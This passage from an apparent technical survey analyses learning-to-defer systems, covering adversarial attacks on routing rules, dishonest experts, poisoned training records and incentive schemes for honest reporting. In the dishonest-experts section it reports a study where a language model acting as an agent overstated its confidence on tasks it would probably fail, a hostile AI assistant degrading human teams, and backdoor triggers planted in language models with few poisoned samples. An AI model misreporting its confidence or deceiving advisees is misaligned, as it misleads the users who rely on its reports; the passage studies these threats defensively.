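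A guarantee is possible if the expert reacts only to the last $m$ decisions. The system divides the cases into blocks longer than $m$ and uses one option throughout each block, a technique that *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also describes. For most of each block, the system can then observe how the expert behaves under a steady rule. But learning is slow, because each block provides only one comparison. With five options, a memory of 50 films and blocks of 1,000, Exp3's bound for a million films is about 127,000 extra errors. The first 50 films of each block could add another 50,000, for a total increase in the error rate of about 18 percentage points.

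The deferral-specific guarantees do not cover experts who react to the system's choices. Bordt and von Luxburg assume that the human follows a fixed policy, and Dang and colleagues exclude changes that depend on the system's choices. Montreuil and colleagues assume that consulting an expert does not change the answers or outcomes, as when a forecast does not affect the weather.

Under Hedge and Exp3, the system's expected accuracy still cannot fall below the model's by more than the ordinary regret bound, provided that earlier routing affects neither the incoming films nor their true diagnoses. A fixed model gives the same answer to a film whatever the system did before, so its error count is also what the hospital would have had by using the model throughout. The bound therefore holds even if an expert knows the current weights but not the next random choice, although such an expert can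 make the system waste its tests.

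## Attacks that alter the input to change who decides

An attacker can damage a deferral system without influencing any of its experts. A small change to the pixels of a film can alter which decision-maker the deferral rule scores highest. If an attacker alters film A so that it stays with the model, expected accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.80, even though the radiologist is as accurate as before.

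Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, apply this idea to the deferral rules of two-stage systems. They assume the alteration affects only the deferral rule, so the model and the experts answer as they would have on the original image.

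### The attacker's objectives

Number the model 0 and the experts 1 to $J$. Let $c_j$ be the cost of leaving a case to decision-maker $j$, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, plus any consultation fee. The attacker may replace the input $x$ with any $x'$ that satisfies

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\leq\gamma.$$

In the main image experiment, the attack may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, about 3 per cent of the range.

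Let $\Phi_j(x')$ be minus the logarithm of the softmax share that the rule gives to decision-maker $j$. It is close to zero when $j$ has nearly the whole share. An untargeted attack aims to make the system's decisions as bad as possible, by solving

$$\max_{x'}\;\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,\Phi_j(x'),\qquad\text{where}\quad\tau_j=\sum_{i\neq j}c_i.$$

The weight $\tau_j$ is the total cost of all the other decision-makers, so it is smallest for the one who would do worst. The sum is largest when that decision-maker has nearly the whole share, so the attack tends to send the case to them.

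A targeted attack minimises $\Phi_t(x')$ to send the case to a decision-maker $t$ whom the attacker has chosen. Montreuil and colleagues multiply this by a weight $\tau_t$, but the weight does not depend on $x'$, so it does not change the solution unless it is zero.

The untargeted attack requires more knowledge than the targeted attack, which doesn't depend on anyone's answers. To calculate the weights in the untargeted attack, the attacker needs the correct answer and the answer that each expert would give. Simulated experts' answers are already recorded, but an attacker facing a live radiologist would have to guess. If the errors of the model and the radiologist on film A are independent, an attacker who knows both answers can reduce accuracy to 0.72, because the system is then right only when both are right. An attacker who knows only their average accuracies can reduce it only to 0.80.

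Both attacks use projected gradient descent. The attacker repeatedly changes the input a little in the direction that most improves the objective, and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. The attacker needs access to the rule's parameters or a good copy of the rule.

Montreuil and colleagues suggest a financial motive for targeted attacks. If a system pays a specialist for each case, an attacker colluding with that specialist can divert extra cases to them and share the fees. Such an attack can be hard to detect from accuracy alone. On films like film B, the radiologist is only five percentage points less accurate than the model, so diverting 1,000 of them would earn 1,000 extra fees and cause only about 50 extra errors. The operator would be more likely to notice the change in each expert's share of cases.

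### A worst-case deferral loss

The defence starts from a version of the deferral loss that takes every permitted alteration into account:

$$\tilde\ell=\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,\max_{x'}\mathbb{1}[r(x')\neq j]\;-\;(J-1)\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j.$$

Without the maximum, and with $x$ in place of $x'$, this expression equals the cost of the decision-maker whom the rule selects, which is the ordinary deferral loss. With one expert, it simplifies to

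$$\tilde\ell=c_0\,\max_{x'}\mathbb{1}[r(x')=0]+c_1\,\max_{x'}\mathbb{1}[r(x')=1].$$

For film A, the expected loss is 0.10 if every permitted version of the film goes to the radiologist and 0.20 if every version stays with the model. If the attacker can change who decides, the loss is counted as 0.30, the sum of the two. This is more than any attacker could achieve, because a film receives only one answer.

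The exaggeration grows with the number of decision-makers, because the formula adds up all their costs whenever an attacker can change the route. Suppose an image has four possible decision-makers, two of whom would answer correctly, and the attacker can only move it between those two. The final answer is always right, but the loss is 2. Training on this loss therefore favours rules that always send similar inputs to the same decision-maker, even where a change of route would do no harm.

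### The stability penalty

The worst-case loss counts errors, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Montreuil and colleagues first replace each error indicator with a margin loss. This is at its maximum when the intended decision-maker's score is behind another's, and falls to zero once it leads by at least $\rho$. But the margin loss is not convex, which makes it hard to optimise, so they replace it with

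$$\tilde\Phi_j(x)=\Phi_j^{\rho}(x)+\nu\,\max_{x'}\big\lVert\Delta_j(x')-\Delta_j(x)\big\rVert_2.$$

The first term is the ordinary softmax loss with all scores divided by $\rho$. The second term, weighted by $\nu$, is a stability penalty. It grows with the largest change that a permitted alteration can cause in $\Delta_j(x)$, the list of gaps between decision-maker $j$'s score and each of the other scores.

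For example, the radiologist's score might exceed the model's by 2 on some film. If an attacker could reduce this lead to 0.5, the penalty would be $1.5\nu$. The penalty would be the same if an alteration increased the lead to 3.5, although that would make the correct route more secure.

The full training objective, which the paper calls SARD, sums $\tau_j\tilde\Phi_j(x)$ over all decision-makers, averages this sum over the training cases and adds a standard penalty on large network weights. It is convex in the scores but not in the weights of a neural network.

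Finding the worst alteration greatly increases the computation needed for training. With $T$ steps of projected gradient descent for each of the $J+1$ decision-makers, one pass through the data takes $1+(J+1)T$ times as much computation as usual. The CIFAR-100 experiment used four decision-makers and 40 steps, which gives a factor of 161. The defended rule also trained for three times as many passes as the undefended one, so its training took about 480 times as much computation in total. Montreuil and colleagues consider the overhead modest on current hardware, and the networks that make the routing decision are small.

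### What the consistency bound requires

Montreuil and colleagues prove that minimising the margin loss also minimises the worst-case deferral loss if the family of rules meets two conditions. The family must be symmetric, which means that swapping the scores of any two decision-makers gives another rule in the family. It must also be "locally $\rho$-consistent", which means that for every input it contains a rule whose scores stay in the same order and at least $\rho$ apart under all permitted alterations. Linear models and neural networks meet this second condition for some $\rho$.

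Suppose the fixed model's loss is within $\epsilon_0$ of the best possible and the rule's margin loss is within $\epsilon_1$ of its minimum. In its simplest form, the bound is then

$$\text{excess worst-case loss}\;\leq\;\epsilon_0+C\,\epsilon_1.$$

The paper gives $C=\log 2\approx0.69$ for the logarithmic version of the loss, but this is too small. Suppose the model is always right and the only expert is always wrong. A rule that sends a film to the expert has a worst-case loss of 1, while the best rule has a loss of 0. The margin loss of this rule is at most $\log 2$ above the minimum, so $C$ must be at least $1/\log 2\approx1.44$. The correction changes the size of the bound but not the claim of consistency.

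A more serious problem is that the simple form of the bound leaves out terms called minimizability gaps, which measure how much worse a single rule for all inputs must be than a separate best rule for each input. The paper states that these gaps vanish if the rule can be any function, which is true without an attacker but can fail with one. Suppose one film should go to the radiologist and a very similar one should stay with the model. If an attacker can turn both into the same altered film, the rule must treat them the same way, so at least one will go to the wrong decision-maker.

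The simple bound is therefore safe only if inputs with different best decision-makers are more than $2\gamma$ apart. This assumption may be reasonable for images, because two different photographs rarely match to within 16 brightness levels at every pixel. It is less plausible for tables of numbers, where two records can be almost identical.

The guarantee also has to carry over from the margin loss to the smooth loss that the experiments use. This requires the smooth loss to be at least as large as the margin loss, which holds if $\nu$ is large enough. With four decision-makers and $\rho=1$, $\nu=\sqrt3\approx1.7$ is sufficient, but the CIFAR-100 experiment used $\nu=0.01$.

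The inequality can fail when $\nu$ is small. With one expert, for example, suppose an attack changes the radiologist's score from 5 ahead to 5 behind. The margin loss is 0.69, but with $\nu=0.01$ the smooth loss is about 0.11, of which 0.10 is the penalty. The theorem therefore does not cover the rules trained in the experiments, and the support for them comes from the measured results.

### Results for two-stage systems

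For CIFAR-100, Montreuil and colleagues simulated three experts. Each was right 94 per cent of the time on the classes it knew and guessed on the rest. The first expert knew 58 of the 100 classes, the second 47 and the third 5. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs. The last column gives the accuracy of each attack's target when that target decides every case.

| Attack | Undefended rule | Defended rule | Target alone |
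|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 67.0 | – |
| Untargeted | 17.2 | 49.8 | – |
| Steer to the model | 61.1 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| Steer to expert 1 | 54.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| Steer to expert 2 | 45.4 | 62.1 | 45.1 |
| Steer to expert 3 (weak) | 13.4 | 64.8 | 5.8 |

When the attack targeted the model or either of the first two experts, the undefended system was almost exactly as accurate as that target alone, which suggests that the attacker controlled nearly every routing decision. The untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 17.2 per cent, far below the 41 per cent expected from choosing a decision-maker at random.

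The defence greatly reduced the damage, but on unaltered images it cut deferral's accuracy gain over the model alone from 11.8 points to 6.0. Under the untargeted attack, even the defended system was 11 points less accurate than the model alone.

Which system is most accurate overall therefore depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker uses the untargeted attack on fewer than about 15 per cent of images, chosen at random, the undefended system is the most accurate. Between 15 and 35 per cent, the defended system is. Above 35 per cent, switching deferral off and using the model for every image gives higher accuracy than either system. These figures depend on the assumption that the attack cannot change the model's own answers.

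The defence reduced performance less in the other two tests. The California Housing test involves estimating house prices, with three expert networks each trained on one part of the state. The undefended system's root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.17 on unaltered data. It rose to 0.29 under the untargeted attack and to about 0.40 when the attacker steered cases to the southern or northern expert. The defended system's error was 0.17 without an attack and at most 0.18 under attack, compared with 0.27 for the model alone.

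The Pascal VOC test involved finding and identifying objects in photographs, with one expert network trained on animals and the other on vehicles. The measure was mean average precision, a score out of 100 that depends on both locating and labelling objects correctly. The undefended system scored 44.4 on unaltered images and 9.7 under the untargeted attack. It scored 17.4 when the attacker steered images to the animal expert and 20.4 when the attacker steered them to the vehicle expert. Those experts scored 17.2 and 20.0 on their own, so the attacker again had almost complete control over who decided. The defended system scored 43.9 without an attack and between 39.0 and 39.7 with one. The model alone scored 39.5, so in this test the defence kept most of the benefit of deferral when there was no attack and lost almost nothing relative to the model when there was one.

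### Attacking prediction and routing together

Because one-stage training often uses a single network for labels and deferral, the model can mislabel an altered film, fail to send it to a reliable radiologist, or send it to a radiologist when its own label would have been right. A targeted attacker can choose the diagnosis as well as the decision-maker. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the defence to this setting.

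With $K$ labels and $J$ experts, the network has $K+J$ possible outcomes. Let $\mu_j$ be the cost of outcome $j$, and let $h(x')$ be the outcome that the network selects for an altered input. The new loss is

$$\tilde\ell=\sum_{j=1}^{K+J}\mu_j\,\max_{x'}\mathbb{1}[h(x')=j].$$

Unlike the two-stage loss, this loss counts only the outcomes that an attacker can reach, but it is still an upper bound on the damage from a single alteration. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, the radiologist would miss it, and an attacker can produce either "no pneumonia" or a deferral. The loss is 2, although the patient can receive only one wrong diagnosis.

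Minimising an upper bound can select the wrong rule. Suppose one rule lets an attacker reach three different wrong outcomes on only one film, while a second lets the attacker reach one wrong outcome on each of two films. The first rule allows one error and the second allows two, but their losses are 3 and 2, so training would select the second.

When the task is to predict a number, a separate network makes the prediction, so the defence has to protect both that network and the one that chooses the route. The loss uses the model's largest error under any permitted alteration. This alteration can differ from the one that changes the route, which makes the bound looser still.

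The surrogate again combines a softmax loss with a stability penalty. Montreuil and colleagues prove consistency with the new loss under the same two conditions, so the earlier points about the constant and overlapping inputs also apply. The proof that the smooth loss is an upper bound requires a penalty weight of at least $\sqrt{K+J-1}/\rho$. For CIFAR-10 with three experts this is about 3.5, but the experiment's listed weight is 0.002. Training must also search for a separate alteration for each of the 13 outcomes.

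Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. DermaMNIST contains images of skin lesions in seven classes. Communities and Crime contains social and economic data about US communities, and COIL 2000 describes insurance customers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two image datasets and RMSE for the others. In the targeted attacks, the target was a randomly chosen outcome.

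| Dataset | Training | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | Standard | 82.7 | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| | Defended | 75.6 | 52.0 | 68.7 |
| DermaMNIST (accuracy) | Standard | 83.4 | 30.8 | 27.1 |
| | Defended | 81.8 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| Communities and Crime (RMSE) | Standard | 9.96 | 18.08 | 56.74 |
| | Defended | 12.09 | 12.13 | 19.67 |
| COIL 2000 (RMSE) | Standard | 7.02 | 11.61 | 8.31 |
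| | Defended | 7.39 | 7.41 | 7.40 |

The defence helped against both attacks on every dataset. On Communities and Crime, it reduced the error under the targeted attack by 37 points, or about 65 per cent (the paper describes this as "nearly 37%"). On unaltered data, the defence lowered accuracy by 7 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than 2 on DermaMNIST. It raised error by about a fifth on Communities and Crime, though the paper calls the performance comparable.

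The table also shows that the untargeted attack was not the strongest available. An untargeted attacker can use any alteration available to a targeted one, so the strongest untargeted attack must do at least as much damage as any targeted attack. But with standard training, steering towards a random outcome did more damage than the untargeted attack on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100, steering to the weak expert also did more damage, reducing accuracy to 13.4 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent for the untargeted attack. A better search for alterations might therefore do more damage to the defended systems too, so their accuracy under attack is best read as an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

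The paper's measurements of worst-case loss have a similar problem. On CIFAR-10 with standard training, the reported loss is 0.75, although the targeted attack made the system wrong on 80 per cent of images. If every wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, an upper bound on the average loss cannot be lower than the error rate under a permitted attack. The reported values may come from an incomplete search or a different scale.

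Both papers compare their defences only with undefended training. Montreuil and colleagues say that adapting general adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered examples, is outside the scope of the one-stage paper. The experiments therefore show that a defence is worthwhile under these attacks, but not whether the new losses work better than a simpler defence.

### The limits of a robust route

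The assumption that altering an input leaves the experts' answers unchanged is realistic in some systems. For example, a hospital might send a compressed copy of each film to the deferral software and the original to the radiologist. An attacker who altered only the copy would change only who decides the case. Even a radiologist who received the altered film might read it correctly if the changes were too small to notice.

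The assumption is much less plausible when the experts are neural networks, as in the Pascal VOC test, because an altered photograph could mislead the experts as well as the deferral rule. Montreuil and colleagues argue that developers can make each decision-maker robust separately before training the rule, but the reported accuracies would then depend on how well those defences worked. One-stage training removes the assumption for the model but keeps it for the experts. Both papers use only simulations or trained models as experts, so neither tested how people respond to altered inputs.

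The limit on the size of the alteration also restricts which attacks are covered. It suits an attacker who wants to avoid notice by changing every pixel slightly, but it does not cover one who adds a visible marker to one corner of a film, rotates the film, or changes a patient's recorded age from 30 to 80. Such changes can far exceed the limit and still look like an ordinary case. In tabular data, even a small numerical change can produce an implausible record.

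Even a perfect defence against input changes that alter who decides would not ensure that the final decision is correct. If a radiologist begins to lie, or someone has falsified the records that made the radiologist look reliable, the defended rule will keep sending films to that radiologist. An honest colleague who tries to redirect a case by making a small change to the film will also fail, just as an attacker would.

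## Dishonest experts and altered records

People can also make a deferral system fail deliberately. An expert may misreport for money or answer as a third party wishes, and an intruder may alter the record of an expert's past work. Little deferral research has examined these threats. Montreuil and colleagues tested attacks that change only the input, and in the closest result on misreporting for gain, the dishonest party is an AI. The remaining evidence comes from studies in neighbouring fields, such as data poisoning and crowdsourcing, that did not involve deferral systems.

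### Experts who profit from the routing

An expert who is paid per case has a reason to attract cases. In the design of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the experts who review deferred queries also supply the only evidence about the language model's accuracy. With an empty queue, the system defers when that accuracy is below 69 per cent, so it should stop deferring at a confidence level where the model is right 80 per cent of the time. But if a reviewer contradicts one in seven of the model's correct answers, the model's measured accuracy falls below 69 per cent, and the system keeps deferring and paying the reviewer. The paper excludes this possibility by assuming that experts are always right.

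A salaried expert may want fewer cases. If a radiologist is right on 90 per cent of a tedious type of film and the model on 80 per cent, the radiologist can avoid those films by deliberately misreading one in eight of those they would otherwise read correctly. This lowers their accuracy to about 79 per cent, so the system assigns such films to the model and collects no new readings from the radiologist that could expose the deception.

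Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse a similar incentive with the roles reversed. A human user decides whether to hand a task to an AI agent. Doing the task herself costs her $e$ and always works. Delegating costs a smaller fee $c$ but may fail, and success is worth $r$. She should delegate if the probability of success is above

$$1-\frac{e-c}{r}.$$

The agent knows this probability and reports it as high or low. It collects the fee even if it fails. The user sees how well the agent performs only on the tasks she delegates.

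Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. An agent that expects to fail may also under-report, because a rejected agent leaves no evidence of its weakness. Under-reporting occurs only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

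They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that such reporting destroys 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. A user who fully understood the agent's incentives could recover less than a third of this loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

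These percentages may not apply to human experts, because they have professional reputations and consciences. The theoretical argument is more general and gives reason for caution whenever a deferral system asks experts how confident they are or which cases suit them. Estimating $a(x)$ from past answers avoids self-reports, but experts can still distort those answers.

An expert who acts for somebody else is harder to detect, because they may need to lie only rarely. If a bribed radiologist gives false answers on 5 films out of 1,000, their accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 per cent, a smaller change than the estimate's sampling error of about one percentage point. Honest experts can also be deceived. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), a hostile AI assistant lowered the performance of the human teams it advised.

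### Twenty altered records

An attacker who can edit the stored history can influence deferral without a corrupt expert. In Mozannar and Sontag's softmax surrogate, changing an expert's recorded answer on one film from wrong to right adds the loss term that favours deferral for that film.

A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 records, of which 200 are chest X-rays of infants. The radiologist read 140 of these correctly and the model 160, so the system should leave such films to the model. An attacker changes 20 of the radiologist's 60 wrong answers to right ones. The radiologist now also appears to have 160 correct answers, and a rule that defers when the two are tied sends every infant's film to the radiologist. Accuracy on these films drops from 80 to 70 per cent, although the attacker has altered only 0.2 per cent of the dataset.

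Each false reference label has an even larger effect when there are only two possible answers. If the model read a film correctly and the radiologist misread it, reversing the label makes the radiologist appear right and the model wrong. Ten such changes bring both to 150 correct readings.

A check of overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. Infants' films are 2 per cent of all cases, so a ten-point drop on them lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points. That is less than the sampling error of a test on 10,000 new cases, which is 0.3 points for a system that is right about 90 per cent of the time. A test that reuses the altered records would show no drop, because the radiologist is recorded there as right on 80 per cent of the infants' films.

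More generally, if the model's accuracy exceeds the expert's by $g$ on a group with $n$ of the $N$ records, the attacker has to alter $gn$ stored answers. The system then loses $g$ in accuracy on a share $n/N$ of its cases, so overall accuracy falls by $gn/N$, the same as the share of records altered. If the rule only counts correct answers in each group, the earlier bound on excess error implies that altered answers cannot do more average damage than this, wherever the attacker places them, though false labels can do up to twice as much. The attacker can still choose who suffers the damage. A neural network might spread the effect to similar films or smooth it out, so these figures are only a guide for trained rules.

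An auditor who suspects the infants' films could compare the stored answers with the original signed reports. Checking 21 of the 200 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one alteration. An auditor who does not know where to look would have to check about 1,090 of the 10,000 records to have the same chance.

This comparison cannot detect secret help that a radiologist had with the original readings if the stored answers are genuine. Only new readings can reveal it. To distinguish an accuracy of 70 per cent from one of 80, an auditor needs about 110 films with reliable diagnoses, if the test is to catch four in five such radiologists and wrongly accuse one in twenty honest ones. The auditor would need that many for every group under suspicion.

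### Poisoning experiments on classifiers

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this kind of local damage in ordinary classifiers. The attacker can add training records but cannot see the existing ones or the trained model's parameters. The attacker sorts separate data of the same kind into about 100 clusters of similar cases, then picks a cluster and adds examples from it with a wrong label.

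Adding 126 images to a CIFAR-10 training set of 25,000 raised the error rate on the worst-hit cluster by 74 percentage points. In the attacks on the five worst-hit clusters, accuracy on all other images fell by an average of 1.3 points. An operator might notice a drop of that size, but only by comparing the system with an unpoisoned version.

Many groups are much harder to attack. In a test on movie reviews with a large language model, adding as many false examples as a cluster already contained raised the error rate on the ten worst-hit clusters by only 8 percentage points on average. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) used stronger attacks on a dataset about adults' incomes and also found large differences between groups.

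Jagielski and colleagues prove that a learning method is vulnerable to added records if the data consist of $k$ separate groups and the method makes one decision for each group. An attacker who adds at most $n/k$ records to a dataset of $n$ can make it more likely than not that the method returns a different classifier. The smallest group has at most $n/k$ records, and the attacker can add an equal number with the opposite label, so the true labels can no longer be identified from the data. With 10,000 records in 50 groups, the limit is 200 added records. In the deferral example, the attacker needed only 20 changes because they had to close a ten-point gap, not outweigh a whole group.

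Existing defences gave uneven protection. TRIM repeatedly removes the records that fit the model worst. In tests on photographs of faces, it eliminated a 48-point rise in one group's error rate but increased another group's rise from 24 to 26 points. Another defence, SEVER, reduced these rises to 17 and 18 points.

The impossibility proof covers only defences without human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse and carefully annotated validation set could expose an attack, though whoever builds the set would have to know which groups to include. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains classifiers against deliberately damaging label changes, which are harder to handle than accidental label errors.

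A large dataset does not necessarily protect against tampering. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that the number of samples attackers need to plant a hidden trigger in a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Ordinary evaluations can miss the trigger because the model misbehaves only when it is present. The paper notes that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply training data. In the deferral example, the number of changes needed also depends on the size of the group rather than the whole dataset. If there were a million records but still only 200 infants' films, the attacker would need the same 20 changes.

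### Learning with a corruption budget

A learning method can allow for false labels if it is given a limit on how many there might be. Ni and Lai (2026) prove a result of this kind for systems that learn from human comparisons in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. In each of $K$ rounds, a person compares the system's latest behaviour with a fixed reference. An adversary sees the honest answer and may flip it, up to $C$ times in total. The learner is given $C$ or an upper limit on it.

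The method gives less weight to a comparison when it has little other evidence about that kind of behaviour, because a false answer would then have the most influence. This limits the effect of any single flip, and the method widens its margin of uncertainty by $C$ times that limit. When people's choices are a known function of quality, and quality is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, regret is at most of order

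$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. The number $\kappa$ is larger when people's choices respond more strongly to differences in quality. The system aims for the best average result in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, so $\alpha=1$ is the ordinary average.

Over 10,000 rounds, 20 flips make this expression 20 per cent larger than it would be without an adversary when $\alpha=1$, and 89 per cent larger when $\alpha=0.05$. A system that concentrates on its worst results is therefore more vulnerable to a few false labels.

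In tests without human participants, Ni and Lai simulated 6,000 rounds with 20 flips and $\alpha=0.2$. Under four kinds of attack, their method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for the same number of flips but weighted all comparisons equally. A method that ignored corruption could have lower regret than those that allowed for it, but with 80 flips its stated range of uncertainty failed to contain the truth in every trial.

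A simple deferral rule can use the same idea. If at most $C$ of the expert's stored answers are false, the expert's recorded accuracy on a group of $n$ records is off by at most $C/n$. A cautious system would defer only when the expert's recorded lead over the model is greater than $C/n$. With $C=20$, the expert needs a lead of more than 10 points on the 200 infants' films but only more than 1 point on a group of 2,000. The attack on the infants' films would then fail, but patients in other small groups would lose the benefit of an honest expert who is 5 or 10 points better than the model.

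An operator who has not found the alterations cannot know $C$, but some methods work without its value. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026), which studies how to infer a person's goals from their choices, proves a bound that depends on $C$ without giving its value to the learner. But there $C$ counts every round in which the person fails to make the best choice, including honest mistakes, so a radiologist who is right 90 per cent of the time would contribute about 1,000 corruptions in 10,000 films. Ni and Lai avoid this by modelling random human error separately from the flips.

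Their theorem also requires feedback in every round, which many deferral systems do not receive. It assumes that only the labels can be falsified, but an attacker who can rewrite labels may also be able to alter the stored films. Like other regret bounds, the theorem limits only the total loss, so all of that loss could fall on one small group.

### A few trusted judgements in a hostile crowd

Crowdsourcing researchers have studied what can be learned when most raters are dishonest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable. The others know how the reliable raters behave, can collude, and can answer however they like. A manager who does not know which raters are reliable wants to find the best share $\beta$ of a set of items and can personally judge a few of them.

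The method asks each rater about a random selection of items and estimates which items each rater would put in the top share $\beta$. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they should form one large cluster with similar lists. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters can be that large, and the manager can use their own judgements to choose between them. Without those judgements, the manager could not distinguish the reliable raters from a dishonest majority that imitated them exactly but with the items shuffled.

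With equal numbers of raters and items, the manager finds a set whose average quality is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible, with 99 per cent probability, if each rater judges on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}$$

items and the manager judges on the order of

$$\frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Neither number grows with the size of the collection, but the number of items each rater must judge can be very large. Suppose a quarter of the raters are reliable and the manager wants the better half of the items with $\epsilon=0.2$. Ignoring constants, the manager judges about 180 items, but each rater must judge about 80,000. Since nobody rates the same item twice, the guarantee applies only to very large crowds, not to a department with five radiologists. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary,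 while the manager's is close to the minimum.

Later work built on the idea of combining a lot of untrusted data with a little verified data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) introduces this as the semi-verified model and relates it to methods that return a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is good. *A Data Prism* (2017) shows that, when a crowd has many more workers than questions, the number of verified answers needed can stay constant as the number of questions grows.

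*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) uses verified answers to remove dishonest workers. When the vote on an example suggests that the majority may be wrong, the method obtains the correct label from a trusted source and removes the workers who answered incorrectly. Dishonest workers can therefore avoid removal only by giving correct labels. The method also removes some honest workers, because they make mistakes too.

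A hospital could use these ideas to clean its training labels, with a senior radiologist as the manager. The theory requires the reliable raters to make independent errors and to rank items roughly alike. Radiologists who all miss the same faint shadow violate the first requirement, and specialists in different conditions may violate the second. The hospital would also have to assign films at random during training, because the method relies on random assignment and a deferral rule chooses who reads each film.

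The guarantee applies to the average quality of the selected items, so an error of 0.2 would easily allow all the infants' labels to be false. It also does not cover behaviour after training, so a dishonest radiologist who has to answer correctly to avoid being excluded during training can start lying once the system is in use.

### Paying for honest reports

An organisation can try to remove experts' reason for lying instead of detecting dishonest experts. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) consider $N$ experts who report probabilities and want the system to choose them as often as possible. The system uses one expert's forecast in each round, and then the true outcome becomes known.

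Choosing the expert with the best record so far would encourage experts to gamble, because one slightly behind could overtake the leader with an extreme forecast that happened to be right. Komiyama and colleagues use a lottery instead. For every past round, the system draws one expert at random and gives them a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that expert's forecast. The other experts receive no points for that round. The system then chooses the expert with the fewest points, and repeats the lottery before each new choice.

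The loss must be strictly proper, meaning that an expert's expected loss is lowest when they report what they believe. Under squared error, for example, a radiologist who believes that the probability of pneumonia is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they claim certainty. Honest reporting therefore minimises the expert's chance of receiving a point in every round, and Komiyama and colleagues prove that it maximises their chance of selection in any future round.

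Regret grows as $\sqrt{TN}\log T$ if the system receives all the forecasts, and as $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$ if it receives only the chosen expert's. For five experts and 10,000 films, these rates give about 220 and 790 without the logarithms and constants. The logarithm alone would multiply both by about nine, so the second bound may be too loose to be useful at this scale. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that a truthful method cannot improve on the $\sqrt{TN}$ rate, but have not proved it.

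The second setting resembles a deferral system that pays experts by the case. However, the comparison is with the single best expert for all cases, while deferral depends on choosing different experts for different films. Running a separate lottery for each kind of film would allow this but leave little data for each lottery. With five experts and 200 infants' films, $\sqrt{TN}$ is already about 32. The proof also assumes that experts regard the rounds as independent.

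Experts have only a weak incentive to be honest. Suppose someone bribes the radiologist to report a probability of 0 instead of 0.7. The expected loss rises from 0.21 to 0.70, which raises the chance of a penalty point by 12 percentage points if the lottery draws that radiologist. With five experts, the lottery draws the radiologist one time in five, so the lie adds about a fortieth of a penalty point on average, which a modest bribe could outweigh.

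Above all, the lottery requires the true outcome of every case, but some outcomes, such as those of declined purchases, never become known. If the system used a colleague's opinion instead, experts would gain by predicting that opinion, which would bring back the problem of closed pipelines.

In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) pay experts for their reasons as well as their forecasts. Experts report one after another to a supervisor, who updates a forecast after each report. The payment depends on how much the report raises the logarithm of the probability the supervisor gives to the true outcome. If a radiologist's report moves the supervisor's estimate of pneumonia from 0.6 to 0.9, the radiologist earns 0.41 if the patient has pneumonia and loses 1.39 if not. Writing out reasons takes effort, so the supervisor has to commit in advance to ignoring any report without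 them. With this commitment, honest forecasts and reasons form an equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by deviating while the others stay honest.

This arrangement would change what deferral means, because the supervisor would make the final decision and the expert would only advise. The supervisor would also have to ignore a busy radiologist's answer if it came without reasons, even if it was correct, and radiologists may not believe the supervisor would do so when a patient is waiting.

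Some experts care more about what the system decides than about fees or being chosen. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to influence what a trained system does. It calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever data the other labellers provide. A radiologist whom an insurer pays to overlook injuries has the same kind of motive. The lottery of Komiyama and colleagues does not cover that radiologist, because it assumes experts want only to be chosen.

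## Combining, correcting and limiting expert answers

Under plain deferral, the chosen expert's answer becomes the decision. Robust routing losses protect the choice of expert and trusted judgements clean the training labels, but neither catches a bad answer from a radiologist who has already received the film. The hospital can still ask more people, adjust the answer for known faults, or restrict the answers it will accept.

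### Majority votes

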